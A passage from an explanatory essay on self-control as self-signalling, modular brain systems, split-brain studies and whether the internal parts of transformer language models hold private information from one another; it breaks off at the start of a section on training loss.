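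Being forced to behave well keeps later selves from learning about their willpower. If strict parents make a child resist temptation, weak-willed and strong-willed children act alike, so the child can't learn from that restraint how strong their will is. A person whose confidence was 0.5 on the first day still has a confidence of 0.5 on the second, and will not try without supervision. If left alone on the first day, the same person would sometimes have tried again on the second. External control is still useful for people with very little confidence, who would not have tried on their own.

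### Signalling without a later self

*Self-signalling* means choosing an action partly for what one will learn from it about one's own character. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec developed a different version of the idea. As Bénabou and Tirole describe it, the signal passes between two parts of a person that exist at the same time, like Freud's ego and superego. One part knows the person's true tastes and chooses the action. The other sees only the action, and the person takes pleasure in what the action seems to show. For example, someone might give to charity partly to enjoy thinking of themselves as generous.

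An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky suggests that people choose actions for their value as evidence. The researchers led some participants to believe that tolerating very cold water was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that it was a sign of an unhealthy one. The first group then kept their hands in the water longer than before, and the second group for less time, although doing so could not change the condition of their hearts.

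In Bodner and Prelec's version, the reward is the immediate pleasure of good news about oneself. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a good opinion of oneself is valuable because a later self will act on it. The two therefore differ about an action the person is sure to forget. Someone who enjoys feeling generous still has a reason to give to charity in the first model, but in the second, a weak-willed smoker who is sure to forget a lapse has no reputation to protect.

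### Do people link their choices?

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) tested Ainslie's proposal with students who were impatient about money. For each student, they found two sums such that the student preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but changed their mind when both were ten days further away. They then told the students that they would face the same choice five times, at ten-day intervals. Bénabou and Tirole report how many switched to the larger, later sum:

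| What the students were told | Switched to the patient choice |
|---|---|
| They could choose freely each time | 33% |
| As above, but the first choice was the best guide to the later ones | 46% |
| The first choice would apply to all five | 84% |

The 33% is the most direct evidence for the theory, because these students could have taken the small sum now and waited on every later occasion. The suggestion in the second row raised the share to 46%, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. The suggestion may also have hinted at the answer the experimenters wanted. The 84% is not evidence about precedents, because those students could not choose differently later, but it supports the idea that patience is more attractive when people add up a series of rewards. Ainslie reports the same pattern with slices of pizza.

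Later experiments confirmed parts of this. In 2003, Ainslie and Monterosso let eight rats choose between a little sugar water at once and more after three seconds. All eight were more patient when one choice settled the next three trials. Rats presumably don't judge their own character by their choices, so the result supports the idea that adding up a series of rewards increases patience, but it leaves open whether people treat their choices as precedents.

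In 2010, Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues offered students four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller sum after one day and a larger one after ten. According to Ainslie, smokers became more patient when they had to make all the choices at once, or when the experimenters suggested that their first choice would predict the later ones. Neither change made non-smokers more patient. Ainslie suggests that non-smokers may already have been linking their choices, but the result would be the same if linking had no effect on them.

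Brown's model, in which giving in strengthens the next temptation, also predicts more patience when a choice will recur. This explanation seems less likely here, because taking a small sum of money once would hardly make a student more impatient ten days later. Both explanations are plausible for cigarettes.

These experiments varied how people thought about their later choices, not how well they would remember the earlier ones. Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests a more direct test, in which experimenters could tell some participants that they would see a record of their first choice before making the second, and tell others that they would not. If people resist temptation to protect their later confidence, those who expect to see the record should be more patient the first time.

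## Why do rules without exceptions help when lapses are ambiguous?

A person may clearly remember having a drink on Saturday and still not know what it showed about their willpower. They might have been at a friend's wedding or at the end of a terrible week. If the reason was good, the drink was a fair exception and later selves can carry on as before, but if it was only an excuse, those later selves have learned that the rule doesn't hold. People can nearly always find a reason for giving in, so a later self who remembers the reason often can't tell whether it was a good one or an excuse.

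Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, describes people trying out reasons why "today is special" and adjusting them until they seem believable. A reason that later selves will accept lets the person drink today without losing confidence in the rule, but similar reasons soon turn up. In an example from Ainslie's 2012 article, an alcoholic decides that drinking on New Year's Eve would not make her less likely to stay sober the rest of the year. She may be right, but the same may be true of her birthday, a friend's birthday and eventually every Saturday.

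### A line that is hard to move

A bright-line rule admits no exceptions, so any breach is unmistakable. Ainslie argues that such rules withstand excuses better than rules of moderation because the line between some drinking and none is the only obvious one. A rule of moderation could allow two drinks or three, and neither limit stands out, so someone who has had two can move the limit to three and still feel that they have a rule. Ainslie compares this to how countries can bargain over tariffs by degrees but treat any use of a nuclear weapon as a breach.

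Eating and spending have no such boundary, since everyone has to do some of both. Ainslie suggests that this helps explain why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. These figures come from separate studies published between 1975 and 2002. They are weak evidence for the theory, because food, alcohol and cigarettes differ in many other ways.

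Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath offer a better comparison, because the people and the cigarettes are the same. They report that abstaining takes them little effort. Ainslie explains this in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* by proposing that appetite grows when there is a chance of satisfying it. People who are certain to refuse dessert hardly want it, while those who only weakly intend to refuse are prone to sudden cravings when the dessert cart arrives. A firm rule may therefore weaken the temptation as well as the excuses. But the Sabbath rule is also a religious law, lasts only one day and is kept by a whole community, so its lack of exceptions may not be the main reason abstaining is easy.

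### When nobody can check the excuse

In the second half of Bénabou and Tirole's model of willpower, the best available rule depends on whether a later self can check excuses. Suppose a drinker is trying to get through a day without alcohol. As in the earlier example, not trying is worth 10 but feels like 20 in the morning, and trying and then giving in is worth 14. On four days in five, holding out is easy and worth 24. The other days are hard, because a wedding or a family crisis makes holding out so unpleasant that it is worth only 13. Giving in is worth more than that, so even the previous day's self would consider it a fair exception on a hard day.

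The drinker always remembers a lapse but may misremember the circumstances. If the day was easy, they recall this with probability ν, which exposes a false excuse. Otherwise, the day seems as though it might have been hard. Bénabou and Tirole find four basic patterns of behaviour:

| | Strong-willed, easy day | Strong-willed, hard day | Weak-willed, easy day | Weak-willed, hard day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
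| **Impulsive** | holds out | gives in | gives in | gives in |
| **Flexible** | holds out | gives in | holds out | gives in |
| **Bright-line** | holds out | holds out | holds out | gives in |
| **Compulsive** | holds out | holds out | gives in | gives in |

On the second of the model's two days, nobody has a reputation left to protect, so everyone who tries follows the impulsive pattern. Trying is worth 22 on average to a strong-willed person and 14 to a weak-willed one. Not trying feels as if it is worth 20, so the drinker tries again only if they are at least 75% confident of being strong-willed. Losing that confidence leaves a strong-willed person 12 worse off and a weak-willed person 4 worse off.

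Suppose giving in feels better than holding out by 1 for a weak-willed person on an easy day, and by 2 for a strong-willed person on a hard day. Both would hold out if a lapse would destroy their confidence. A weak-willed person on a hard day would give in even then.

If ν is 1, the drinker always knows afterwards whether the day was easy. A drinker who starts with a confidence of 0.8 can then sustain the flexible rule. A lapse on an easy day would prove that the drinker was weak-willed, so even weak-willed drinkers abstain on easy days. On a hard day everyone gives in, so a lapse reveals nothing about willpower and the drinker tries again the next day.

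If ν is 0, the flexible rule fails at every level of confidence. Under that rule, strong-willed and weak-willed people give in equally often, so remembering a lapse doesn't help the drinker tell which kind of person they are. A weak-willed person therefore drinks on an easy day, because doing so doesn't lower their confidence.

A bright-line rule restores the deterrent. If strong-willed people never drink, a remembered drink proves weakness whatever the day was like. Weak-willed people then hold out on easy days to protect their confidence. Strong-willed people have to hold out on hard days too, because their later selves would not believe a genuine excuse. The best patterns that people can sustain in this example are:

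| Starting confidence | Every false excuse exposed (ν = 1) | No false excuse exposed (ν = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Strong-willed always hold out; weak-willed hold out on 33% of easy days | Strong-willed always hold out; weak-willed hold out on 42% of easy days |
| 0.8 | Flexible | Bright-line |
| 0.95 | Flexible | Bright-line or impulsive |

People with low confidence are rigid even when they can check every excuse. At a confidence of 0.5, a lapse that revealed nothing would leave them too doubtful to try again, so a strong-willed person resists even on a hard day to prove their strength. When excuses can't be checked, very confident people may give in whenever they are tempted, because at 0.95 they stay confident after a lapse.

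The bright line also requires that strong-willed people can bear the hard days. If they can't, and ν is 0, weak-willed people accept their own excuses more readily the more they trust themselves. Those with a confidence of 0.8 hold out on 92% of easy days, but those with a confidence of 0.9 do so on only 50%, and those above about 0.94 never do.

The compulsive pattern appears when weak-willed people find even easy days too tempting. If excuses can be checked, a strong-willed person whose confidence in their own willpower is 0.8 can lapse on a hard day. If excuses can't be checked, a single lapse would lower that confidence to 0.44, because weak-willed people lapse much more often. The strong-willed person therefore resists temptation on the hard day, although this doesn't restrain weak-willed people.

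Real excuses fall between the two extremes, and people may be able to choose exceptions that are easier to check. Ainslie's example is breaking a diet at Thanksgiving, which later selves are unlikely to treat as a precedent. Thanksgiving comes once a year, and anyone can look up the date. An exception for hard weeks is much more dangerous, because nobody else can say how hard the week was and the person may not remember.

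### What the clearer signal costs

Rules without exceptions make the evidence of a breach stronger. Suppose that a later self knows only whether the person drank, and that someone who ignores the rule drinks every day. Someone who keeps a flexible rule drinks on one day in five, so drinking is 5 times as likely on a given day if the person ignores the rule as if they keep it. Someone who keeps a rule without exceptions drinks only by accident, perhaps on one day in a hundred, which raises this ratio to 100.

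To deter an unjustified drink that gains the person 1, every drink has to lead to a later loss of self-control worth about 1. Under the flexible rule, this penalty also falls on the one day in five when the person has a good reason to drink, so the average loss is 0.2 a day. The bright line reduces the loss from false alarms to about 0.01 a day, but the person has to give up the justified drinks. If accidents are rare, the bright line is better when a justified drink is worth less than the penalty needed to deter an unjustified one.

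In Bénabou and Tirole's model, with a starting confidence of 0.8, strong-willed people lose 0.2 on average under the bright line compared with the flexible rule, because they endure the hard days. Weak-willed people never resist on hard days, but they lose 0.8 on average. Only weak-willed people ever lapse under the bright line, so a single lapse shows them that they are weak-willed, which destroys their confidence, and they stop trying. The same lapse would have done no harm under the flexible rule.

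Bénabou and Tirole use the compulsive pattern to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. They argue that these people restrain themselves too much because they fear finding that they can't restrain themselves at all. The mechanism may describe some of them, but the model is not evidence about what causes an eating disorder. It does imply that people with this pattern would be better off if they could forget their lapses, because they would then have no reason to keep proving their strength.

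Ainslie lists related side effects of relying heavily on personal rules. People become less able to enjoy an experience for its own sake when they treat it as a test, and they may stop noticing their lapses because admitting them has such bad consequences. They also come to prefer criteria that are easy to check over those that matter. A dieter, for example, might count calories exactly but pay little attention to whether the food is healthy.

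People can limit the damage by keeping failures in one area from affecting others. A person who resolves to finish everything they start puts more at stake in each task, but abandoning one book may then make them doubt that they can keep to their diet. People can instead accept that they are hopeless in some areas, such as exercise, so that they can stay confident elsewhere. Ainslie calls these areas "lapse districts".

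### Envelopes, budgets and binges

People set themselves simple financial rules that they could easily break. Bénabou and Tirole describe households that keep cash for food, rent and fun in separate envelopes. A single parent can take beer money from the rent envelope, but the missing cash is harder to explain away than a slightly lower bank balance. When two adults share the money, the envelopes also let them check on each other, so only households with one decision-maker provide clear evidence of self-monitoring.

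In experiments by Chip Heath and Jack Soll, students were willing to pay less for entertainment if they had already spent money on something similar, such as a restaurant meal. A parking fine of the same amount had no such effect, so the students were not simply responding to having less money. In a survey by John Ameriks and colleagues, 37% of respondents set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45% of those said they would spend much more without it. This shows that people believe their budgets restrain them, but does not establish that the budgets actually do.

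Colin Camerer and colleagues found in 1997 that many New York taxi drivers stopped work when they reached a daily earnings target. The target gives a tired driver no excuse for going home early on a slow day. It also makes drivers work longest when customers are scarce and stop early when customers are plentiful, which is the kind of inefficiency the model predicts. Henry Farber disputed the finding in a later study.

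Some people seem to find their own rules too strict. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson asked people to choose between lottery prizes. About 25% preferred a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, to cash of equal or greater value. When the choice was between cash and grocery credit, 92% took the cash. Those who chose the luxury said they would otherwise have spent the money on something sensible, such as rent. They were committing themselves in advance to an indulgence that their rules would later have forbidden.

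Other people can help check excuses. Bénabou and Tirole note that a self-help group or a priest can't stop a drinker from drinking, but both make the drinker think about what happened. A drinker who has to describe a hard week aloud may notice that it was not especially hard. In the model, this raises ν and makes a flexible rule easier to keep. Bénabou and Tirole also consider the opposite, a rule against looking for excuses at all. Such a rule can enforce itself if the person takes any memory of searching for an excuse as a sign that they had none.

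There is some evidence that breaking a rule can lead to collapse. Psychologists have described a sudden loss of control after a single lapse, called the *abstinence violation effect*, in both drinkers and dieters. Ainslie cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. They craved more if they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not the punch contained any. This suggests that beliefs matter, and not just alcohol's effect on appetite, although the volunteers may have craved alcohol because they expected more of it, not because they had lost faith in themselves.

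Ainslie also helped study how people respond to someone else's lapses. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers that falsely reported their partners' moves. Reported defections reduced cooperation more, and for longer, than reported cooperation restored it. If people judge their own lapses in the same way, they will need many successes to regain confidence after one.

Alcoholics Anonymous and similar organisations combine a bright line with protection against collapse. They tell members that they are helpless against alcohol, which rules out experiments with moderation, but ask them to stay sober for only one day at a time. Ainslie suggests that the one-day commitment lets people with a long history of broken promises start again with a promise small enough to believe, but he takes no position on how well the programmes work.

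None of these findings comes from an experiment that assigned some people a strict rule and others a flexible one. Such a trial could give both groups the same goal and let one list a few exceptions in advance. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts that the strict group would lapse less often but be more likely to give up after a lapse, and that the flexible group would do well only if its members could check afterwards whether an exception had applied.

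### Is keeping a rule a matter of prediction?

Some philosophers think that Ainslie and the economists give the wrong reason for keeping a rule. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers a person who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. During the meal, they briefly value a second glass more than refusing it. Bratman gives two explanations of how refusing could be rational, and neither depends on what drinking the second glass would reveal about the person's willpower.

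Bratman argues that the policy represents the person's own point of view better than the wish for a second glass does, because the policy organises the person's thoughts and actions over time, while the wish applies only to tonight.

The other answer is that plans are useful only if people don't abandon them easily, so there is a presumption in favour of keeping them. A judgement that something else would be better usually overrides this presumption, and Bratman calls ignoring such judgements "policy worship". But the diner also knows that they will regret a second glass and be glad if they refuse it, which gives them a reason to discount their present judgement.

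Ainslie objects that philosophers such as Bratman explain willpower as a refusal to reconsider plans, whereas people often think directly about a temptation and still resist it. This objection doesn't apply to Bratman's argument about regret, which is about a diner who does reconsider. Ainslie also suggests that thinking about how one will later see a decision is already a kind of self-prediction. That is partly right, but the diner is predicting how they will feel about tonight's choice, not how they will choose at later dinners.

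The two accounts differ when there are no later dinners. If this is the diner's last chance ever to drink wine, a second glass can't set a precedent, so Ainslie's argument gives them no reason to refuse it. Bratman's still does, because they will regret losing the evening's work. When the same temptation recurs, both reasons can apply.

A related objection is that predicting what one will do is different from deciding what to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that people base predictions on evidence and decisions on reasons for or against the action. A drinker who predicts from past lapses that they will probably drink tonight still has to decide whether to drink. In Ainslie's account, however, such forecasts affect the reasons, since staying sober tonight is worth less if the drinker will probably give in tomorrow.

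This can look like an evasion of responsibility, because the drinker treats their own future choices as outside their control. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, accepts that the charge is partly true but defends a role for self-prediction, because imperfect people have a duty to manage themselves, which requires considering how they are likely to go wrong. On this view, a drinker who avoids the pub because they expect to give in there is acting responsibly. It is harder to defend having a whisky now because one expects to give in tomorrow.

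Gold argues in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* that if a person's successive selves reason separately, earlier selves can try to influence later ones, but none has a rational way to exert willpower. Gold proposes that the selves can instead reason as a team, each asking what the person as a whole should do. A self that reasons this way could refuse a drink without any threat of later punishment.

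Team reasoning alone would not settle which exceptions are fair. In later work, Gold describes temptation as a temporary but predictable shift in judgement, not merely a strong desire. So the self deciding whether tonight is a fair exception is the one whose judgement has shifted, and its forecast of regret may have shifted too. A diner who never drinks doesn't have to make that decision at the table.

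## How much do the systems of one brain know about each other?

A person's later selves have to work out what earlier ones did. The systems of one brain operate at the same time, but visual illusions suggest that they still don't share everything. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who measures the lines and finds them equal still sees one as longer.

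The philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed such cases in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where he proposed that perception depends on modules, systems that each process one kind of input quickly and automatically. A module is *informationally encapsulated*, meaning that it works without access to most of what the rest of the mind holds. The visual module estimates the lengths of the lines from its own input and built-in assumptions, and the reading on the ruler never reaches it. People, in turn, see the module's result but not the steps that led to it. Fodor thought that the processes that form beliefs and plans, by contrast, can draw on anything a person knows.

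### How sealed are the modules?

Many psychologists have claimed that beliefs and desires change what people see. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that none of the evidence was convincing, often because the experiments measured people's judgements or memories instead of their perception. But in a 2006 experiment, Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey. People made it slightly blue, which suggests that a truly grey banana still looked a little yellow to them. A defender of modules can reply that the visual system itself might store the usual colour of bananas.

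Researchers also disagree about whether experience can gradually change a module. Studies from the 1960s found that people in some societies were much less prone to the Müller-Lyer illusion than people in others. Dorsa Amir and Firestone challenged this evidence in 2025, partly because many animals are prone to the illusion too.

The claim that perception is completely sealed off is therefore in doubt, but some information clearly fails to get through, and a theory of monitoring needs only such partial barriers. They also exist outside perception. Rats that have pressed a lever for food for a long time often keep pressing after the food starts to make them ill, although they avoid the food itself.

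### A coordinator that can't see what each system needs

Economists have used these barriers to model the brain as an organisation, like a firm whose departments have information that head office lacks. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models one system that looks ahead and another that cares mainly about the present. Only the second has information about how much the person would enjoy consuming something today. If the forward-looking system granted every request, the other would always ask for more.

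The best solution is to allow more consumption today only in return for more work today, so that exaggerating a request immediately means more work. If the problem is that some rewards are excessively tempting, the best rule is a cap on consumption. Brocas and Carrillo also find that the conflict makes the person less impatient about more distant delays, a pattern that Ainslie's theory takes as its starting point.

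*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) considers someone who does three things at once, such as lifting a cup while following a conversation and picturing a rotating shape. A coordinator divides a fixed supply of processing resources among the three systems responsible. It has information about the movement system's needs, but each of the other two systems has private information about its own. Each of the three performs worse the further its share falls short of its needs, and can discard any excess. The coordinator has no money or other reward to offer, so it can only grant or withhold resources.

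The best rule caps what each of the two systems can get, and each system's cap depends on the other's request, not its own. Up to the cap, a system gets what it asks for, so it gains nothing by asking for more than it needs. Asking for more than the cap doesn't increase what it gets. Each system therefore does best by requesting what it needs, whatever the other does. Neither has to form beliefs about the other, although players usually must under private monitoring.

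Suppose there is 1 unit of resources and the movement system could use all of it. The other two systems each need between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the loss from a shortage equals the square of the shortage. By Alonso and colleagues' formulas, each of these two systems is guaranteed what it needs up to 0.2. If one needs a smaller amount θ, the most the other can get rises to (1 − 2θ)/3.

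| Needs of the two systems | Allocation if the coordinator sees their needs | Allocation if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.07 and 0.07 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| 0.05 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.40 | 0.05 and 0.30 |

The movement system gets the remainder. A coordinator with full information would spread the shortage over all three tasks, so none would be done perfectly. Without that information, easy tasks are done perfectly and hard ones suffer more. In this example, the missing information lowers overall performance by about 20%, while giving one task priority would lower it by about 60%.

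A brain could carry out this rule without explicit requests. The coordinator sends resources to every system at a steady rate, and each system uses them until it has enough. When one stops, the coordinator redirects its share to the others. Alonso and colleagues call this "grab until satiated". A system needs no information about the other systems, or even about its own total needs.

### Does the evidence fit?

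The model predicts that the brain will adjust slowly when the difficulty of tasks changes. If listening has been hard for a while, the coordinator expects it to stay hard and raises the listening system's cap. When listening becomes easy and picturing the shape becomes hard, the system that pictures the shape gets too little for the first few rounds. Similarly, people in task-switching experiments are slower and make more mistakes just after a switch, and brain scans show lingering activity in the system that was busy before.

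Other studies support the model's assumptions. When people do two tasks at once, the total activity in the two systems is less than the sum of their activity when each task is done alone, which suggests a limited supply. In most of these studies, parts of the prefrontal cortex become more active only when people do both tasks together, as expected of a coordinator. But one study found no such increase, and Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator's location and exact role are uncertain.

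Most of this evidence predates the model, which Alonso and colleagues built partly to explain it. A more distinctive prediction is that people will finish an easy task faster if the same task was hard last time, because the coordinator will send resources at a higher rate. They did not test this. They also suggest that self-control and other mental effort compete for glucose, but that idea now looks weaker. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on whether using self-control depletes it and found an effect close to zero.

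### Why would one brain contain conflicting parts?

Natural selection need not eliminate conflict inside a brain, even though it acts largely on whole animals. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) showed mathematically that when physiology limits what a decision-making system can do, the best possible design can include "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, although the whole system has a single purpose.

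For example, an animal has to weigh food against danger, but the wiring for a proper comparison would use too much energy. Its brain might instead have one circuit that always pushes towards food and another that always pushes away from predators, with the stronger push determining what the animal does. Each circuit would promote only one goal, yet this could still be the best brain the animal has the energy to run.

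Alonso and colleagues argue that if brain systems all worked for the common good, each would have to report its needs or judge when another system could make better use of its resources, and either would take more connections than the brain seems to have. They add that slow adjustment to new tasks arises in their model but would not arise if the systems had a common aim. But if systems with a common aim had no way to report their needs, the coordinator would still have to rely on past needs and would still adjust slowly. The evidence on task switching is therefore better support for private information than for selfishness.

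The 2025 article *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* offers a different reason to expect conflict. It describes two routes to action. One is closely tied to emotion and directed at goals that genes have specified because those goals help the genes survive. The other involves multi-step reasoning and can serve the individual's interests instead. For example, a person who decides not to have children may be following the second route, against the goals of the first.

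### When surgeons cut the channel

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half processes the right side of the visual field, controls the right hand and produces speech. The right half processes the left side of the visual field and controls the left hand. Cutting the band removes the main channel between two large systems that can each recognise things and act on them.

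In the classic tests, an experimenter briefly shows a picture on the left while the patient looks straight ahead. The patient says they saw nothing, but their left hand can pick out the matching object. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" appeared on the left. Joe could not explain the drawing.

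*Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged part of this account. As expected, its two patients could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could report, by speaking or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in the field and where it was. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the patients had undivided consciousness despite their divided perception.

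Researchers from both sides of the dispute worked together on the review by de Haan and colleagues. They agree that patients can detect and locate things across the whole visual field, and they give three possible explanations, which could all be partly right:

- Nerve pathways deeper in the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact, may carry some information across.
- Each half of the brain may have some control over the arm on its own side.
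- One half may give the other cues, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

The review leaves open whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

Tests on a newer group of patients gave more traditional results. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger on one hand, and the patient had to indicate the same place on either that hand or the other.

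| Patient | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|
| BT (about 1 cm left) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR (fully cut) | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ (fully cut) | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ (fully cut) | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

When TJ held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, yet she could locate touches accurately with that hand. BT showed no sign of disconnection in any test, including tests of touch and language. Bekir and colleagues had expected the surviving fibres to carry only visual information.

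Brain scans support this result. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that activity in the two halves of the brain remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, even with only a centimetre left. This coordination broke down in patients with no fibres left.

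Bekir and colleagues take their results as evidence against Pinto's account and suggest that cueing may explain the unity he reported. But in their main visual test, patients had to say how many fingers they saw, which is harder than saying whether or where something appeared. Their touch test is a better challenge to Pinto's account because it tested location. The numbers are also small. Patient NR named three of five objects held in the left hand, which counted as a failure only because five trials were too few to rule out guessing.

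Researchers first tested BT almost six years after surgery, so the case doesn't show that a centimetre of fibres is enough straight after the operation. BT's brain may have reorganised around the remaining fibres over those years. Some earlier patients with similar remnants had selective difficulties when researchers tested them within six months. Fernandez (2025) wrote in a university announcement, *New findings in split-brain science*, that minimal connections can "unify consciousness", but the tests measured behaviour and brain activity.

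### Why do the two halves still cooperate?

The halves of a brain may not need to monitor each other to cooperate, since most split-brain patients behave normally in everyday life. Some do have trouble soon after surgery, such as a hand that seems to act on its own. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) believe that each half has its own stream of consciousness, but they report that patients keep up their relationships and that many hold jobs.

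Split-brain surgery leaves the two halves of the brain other ways to share information. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* describes patients who move their heads so that both halves can see something, or talk aloud so that both can hear. De Haan and colleagues recount an experiment with a patient named Joe, in which the right half of his brain saw a number and the left half guessed it aloud. His left hand then pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he got it right. The two halves may have been exchanging information, or Joe may have already known the number and had trouble saying it.

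The shared body also makes most actions public. If the left hand picks up a knife, both halves of the brain can usually see it. Laboratory tests keep what one half perceives from the other, but in ordinary life neither half can easily act unseen. Split-brain patients therefore tell us much more about what happens when two systems lose much of their access to each other's information than about what happens when they can't observe each other's actions.

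The halves also have little reason to cheat. They depend on the same meals, suffer from the same injuries and share a lifetime of habits. Neither half would have gained if Joe's left hand had given false clues. Like the forgetful driver's two selves, they seem to face a team problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

De Haan and colleagues propose a test of whether the halves at least make separate decisions. A patient would choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner read each half's choice separately. If the halves decided independently and had no shared preferences, they would agree only about a quarter of the time. To test whether the halves could be rivals, experimenters would also need a reward that benefited one half and not the other, which is hard to arrange in a single body.

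### Private information without a player

A system can have information that the others lack without being a player, because a player also needs its own aims and choices. The rest of the mind can't inspect how the visual system estimates the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines, but the visual system gains nothing when a person misjudges them. Private information creates an incentive problem only if a system could benefit from using it against the others.

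In *dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, a forum post, the philosopher Daniel Dennett is quoted as saying that we have to think of individual neurons as "micro-agents". His evidence is that parts of the brain can change function. If someone wears a blindfold for weeks, for example, their visual cortex starts adapting to touch. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* instead treats the impulsive and executive systems as parts of the nervous system and only the whole person as an agent, with conflicting interests but still one decision-maker.

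Alonso and colleagues infer that brain systems are selfish from the fact that neurons respond only to certain features and keep firing as long as they detect them. But a smoke alarm responds to smoke in the same way, and it has no aims. Under the best rule in their model, a selfish system and one with no aims would behave identically, since both would use resources until they had enough.

The coordinator could set each system's next cap according to how much that system had just used. A system that pursued its own future performance would then use more than it needed now to get a higher cap later, but one that simply stopped when it had enough would not. Alonso and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the coordinator learns each system's true needs after every round. They also think the systems are probably short-sighted. If so, each has a discount factor close to zero, and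 no threat of later punishment could influence it. A coordinator could still manage such systems with caps, but they could not sustain cooperation by responding to one another over time.

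## Do the parts of a neural network have private information from one another?

A brain system can have information that the others lack without being a player that could exploit it. Researchers can test more directly whether the same is true of the parts of a neural network, because they can read and change every number inside the network.

The parts of a neural network might resemble either poker players or bridge partners. Poker players have private information in the full game-theoretic sense. Each sees cards that the others don't, bets partly on the strength of those cards, and wants to win the others' money. Bridge partners can't see each other's cards either, but they share a score, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

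Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

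### A channel that every later layer can read

For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each part reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any point, the stream is therefore a simple sum:

stream = starting values for the token + everything that earlier parts have added

According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), this is the only channel through which parts communicate across layers and tokens. It looks like a public signal, since every later layer can access the same list.

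In practice, each part reads only some of what is in the stream. Suppose the stream had two numbers, 3 and 5, and a head read only the first. If another part added 4 to the second number, the head would still read 3. Real streams have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and parts read and write along directions that mix many of them.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the directions that each part writes to match the directions that each later part reads. For a writer with weight matrix *W* and a reader with weight matrix *R*, the measure is

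*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *C* is 0 if the reader misses everything the writer adds. If the directions were random, *C*² would average 1/*d*, where *d* is the length of the stream. Across seven models, 70–89% of pairs of heads were far from this chance level. Some were closely matched, and others overlapped less than chance would produce. Training creates this second pattern, which was absent from untrained models and appeared later than the close matches.

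The measure shows which parts could communicate, but not whether they do. As a check, Wang used it to pick out a group of 30 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and froze their outputs. This reduced the model's ability to copy a repeated sequence by 94.7%, compared with 1.9% for random groups of the same size.

Heads that avoid each other's directions may only be reducing interference, not hiding information. Wang compares the stream to a radio band, and two stations may use different frequencies for the same reason. A researcher can also set up a private channel on purpose. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes installing a head that writes along a reserved direction and a unit in a later layer that reads it. But nothing keeps the channel private, since further training could lead any later part to read it too.

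Earlier layers are more limited in the information they can get. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the computation as a graph without loops, in which a part can affect only the parts downstream of it. While the model processes one token, layer 5 gets no information about what layer 20 does. It doesn't get that information directly at the next token either, because its attention heads receive only layer 4's output for earlier tokens. Layer 20 can affect layer 5 only through the token the model chooses, which is fed back in as input.

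| Part | What it can read | What it can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | What earlier layers added, at this token and previous ones | What later layers add |
| Attention head | Certain directions in the same stream | Other directions, and other heads in its layer |
| Expert | The stream for tokens that the router sends to it | Tokens sent elsewhere, and other experts in its layer |

All three kinds of part therefore lack information that other parts have. They also respond to their inputs, which is the minimum requirement for making a choice. Once training ends, however, the weights are fixed, so a head always responds to the same input in the same way. Whether the parts are more like competing poker players or cooperating bridge partners depends on their aims.

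### One loss for every part

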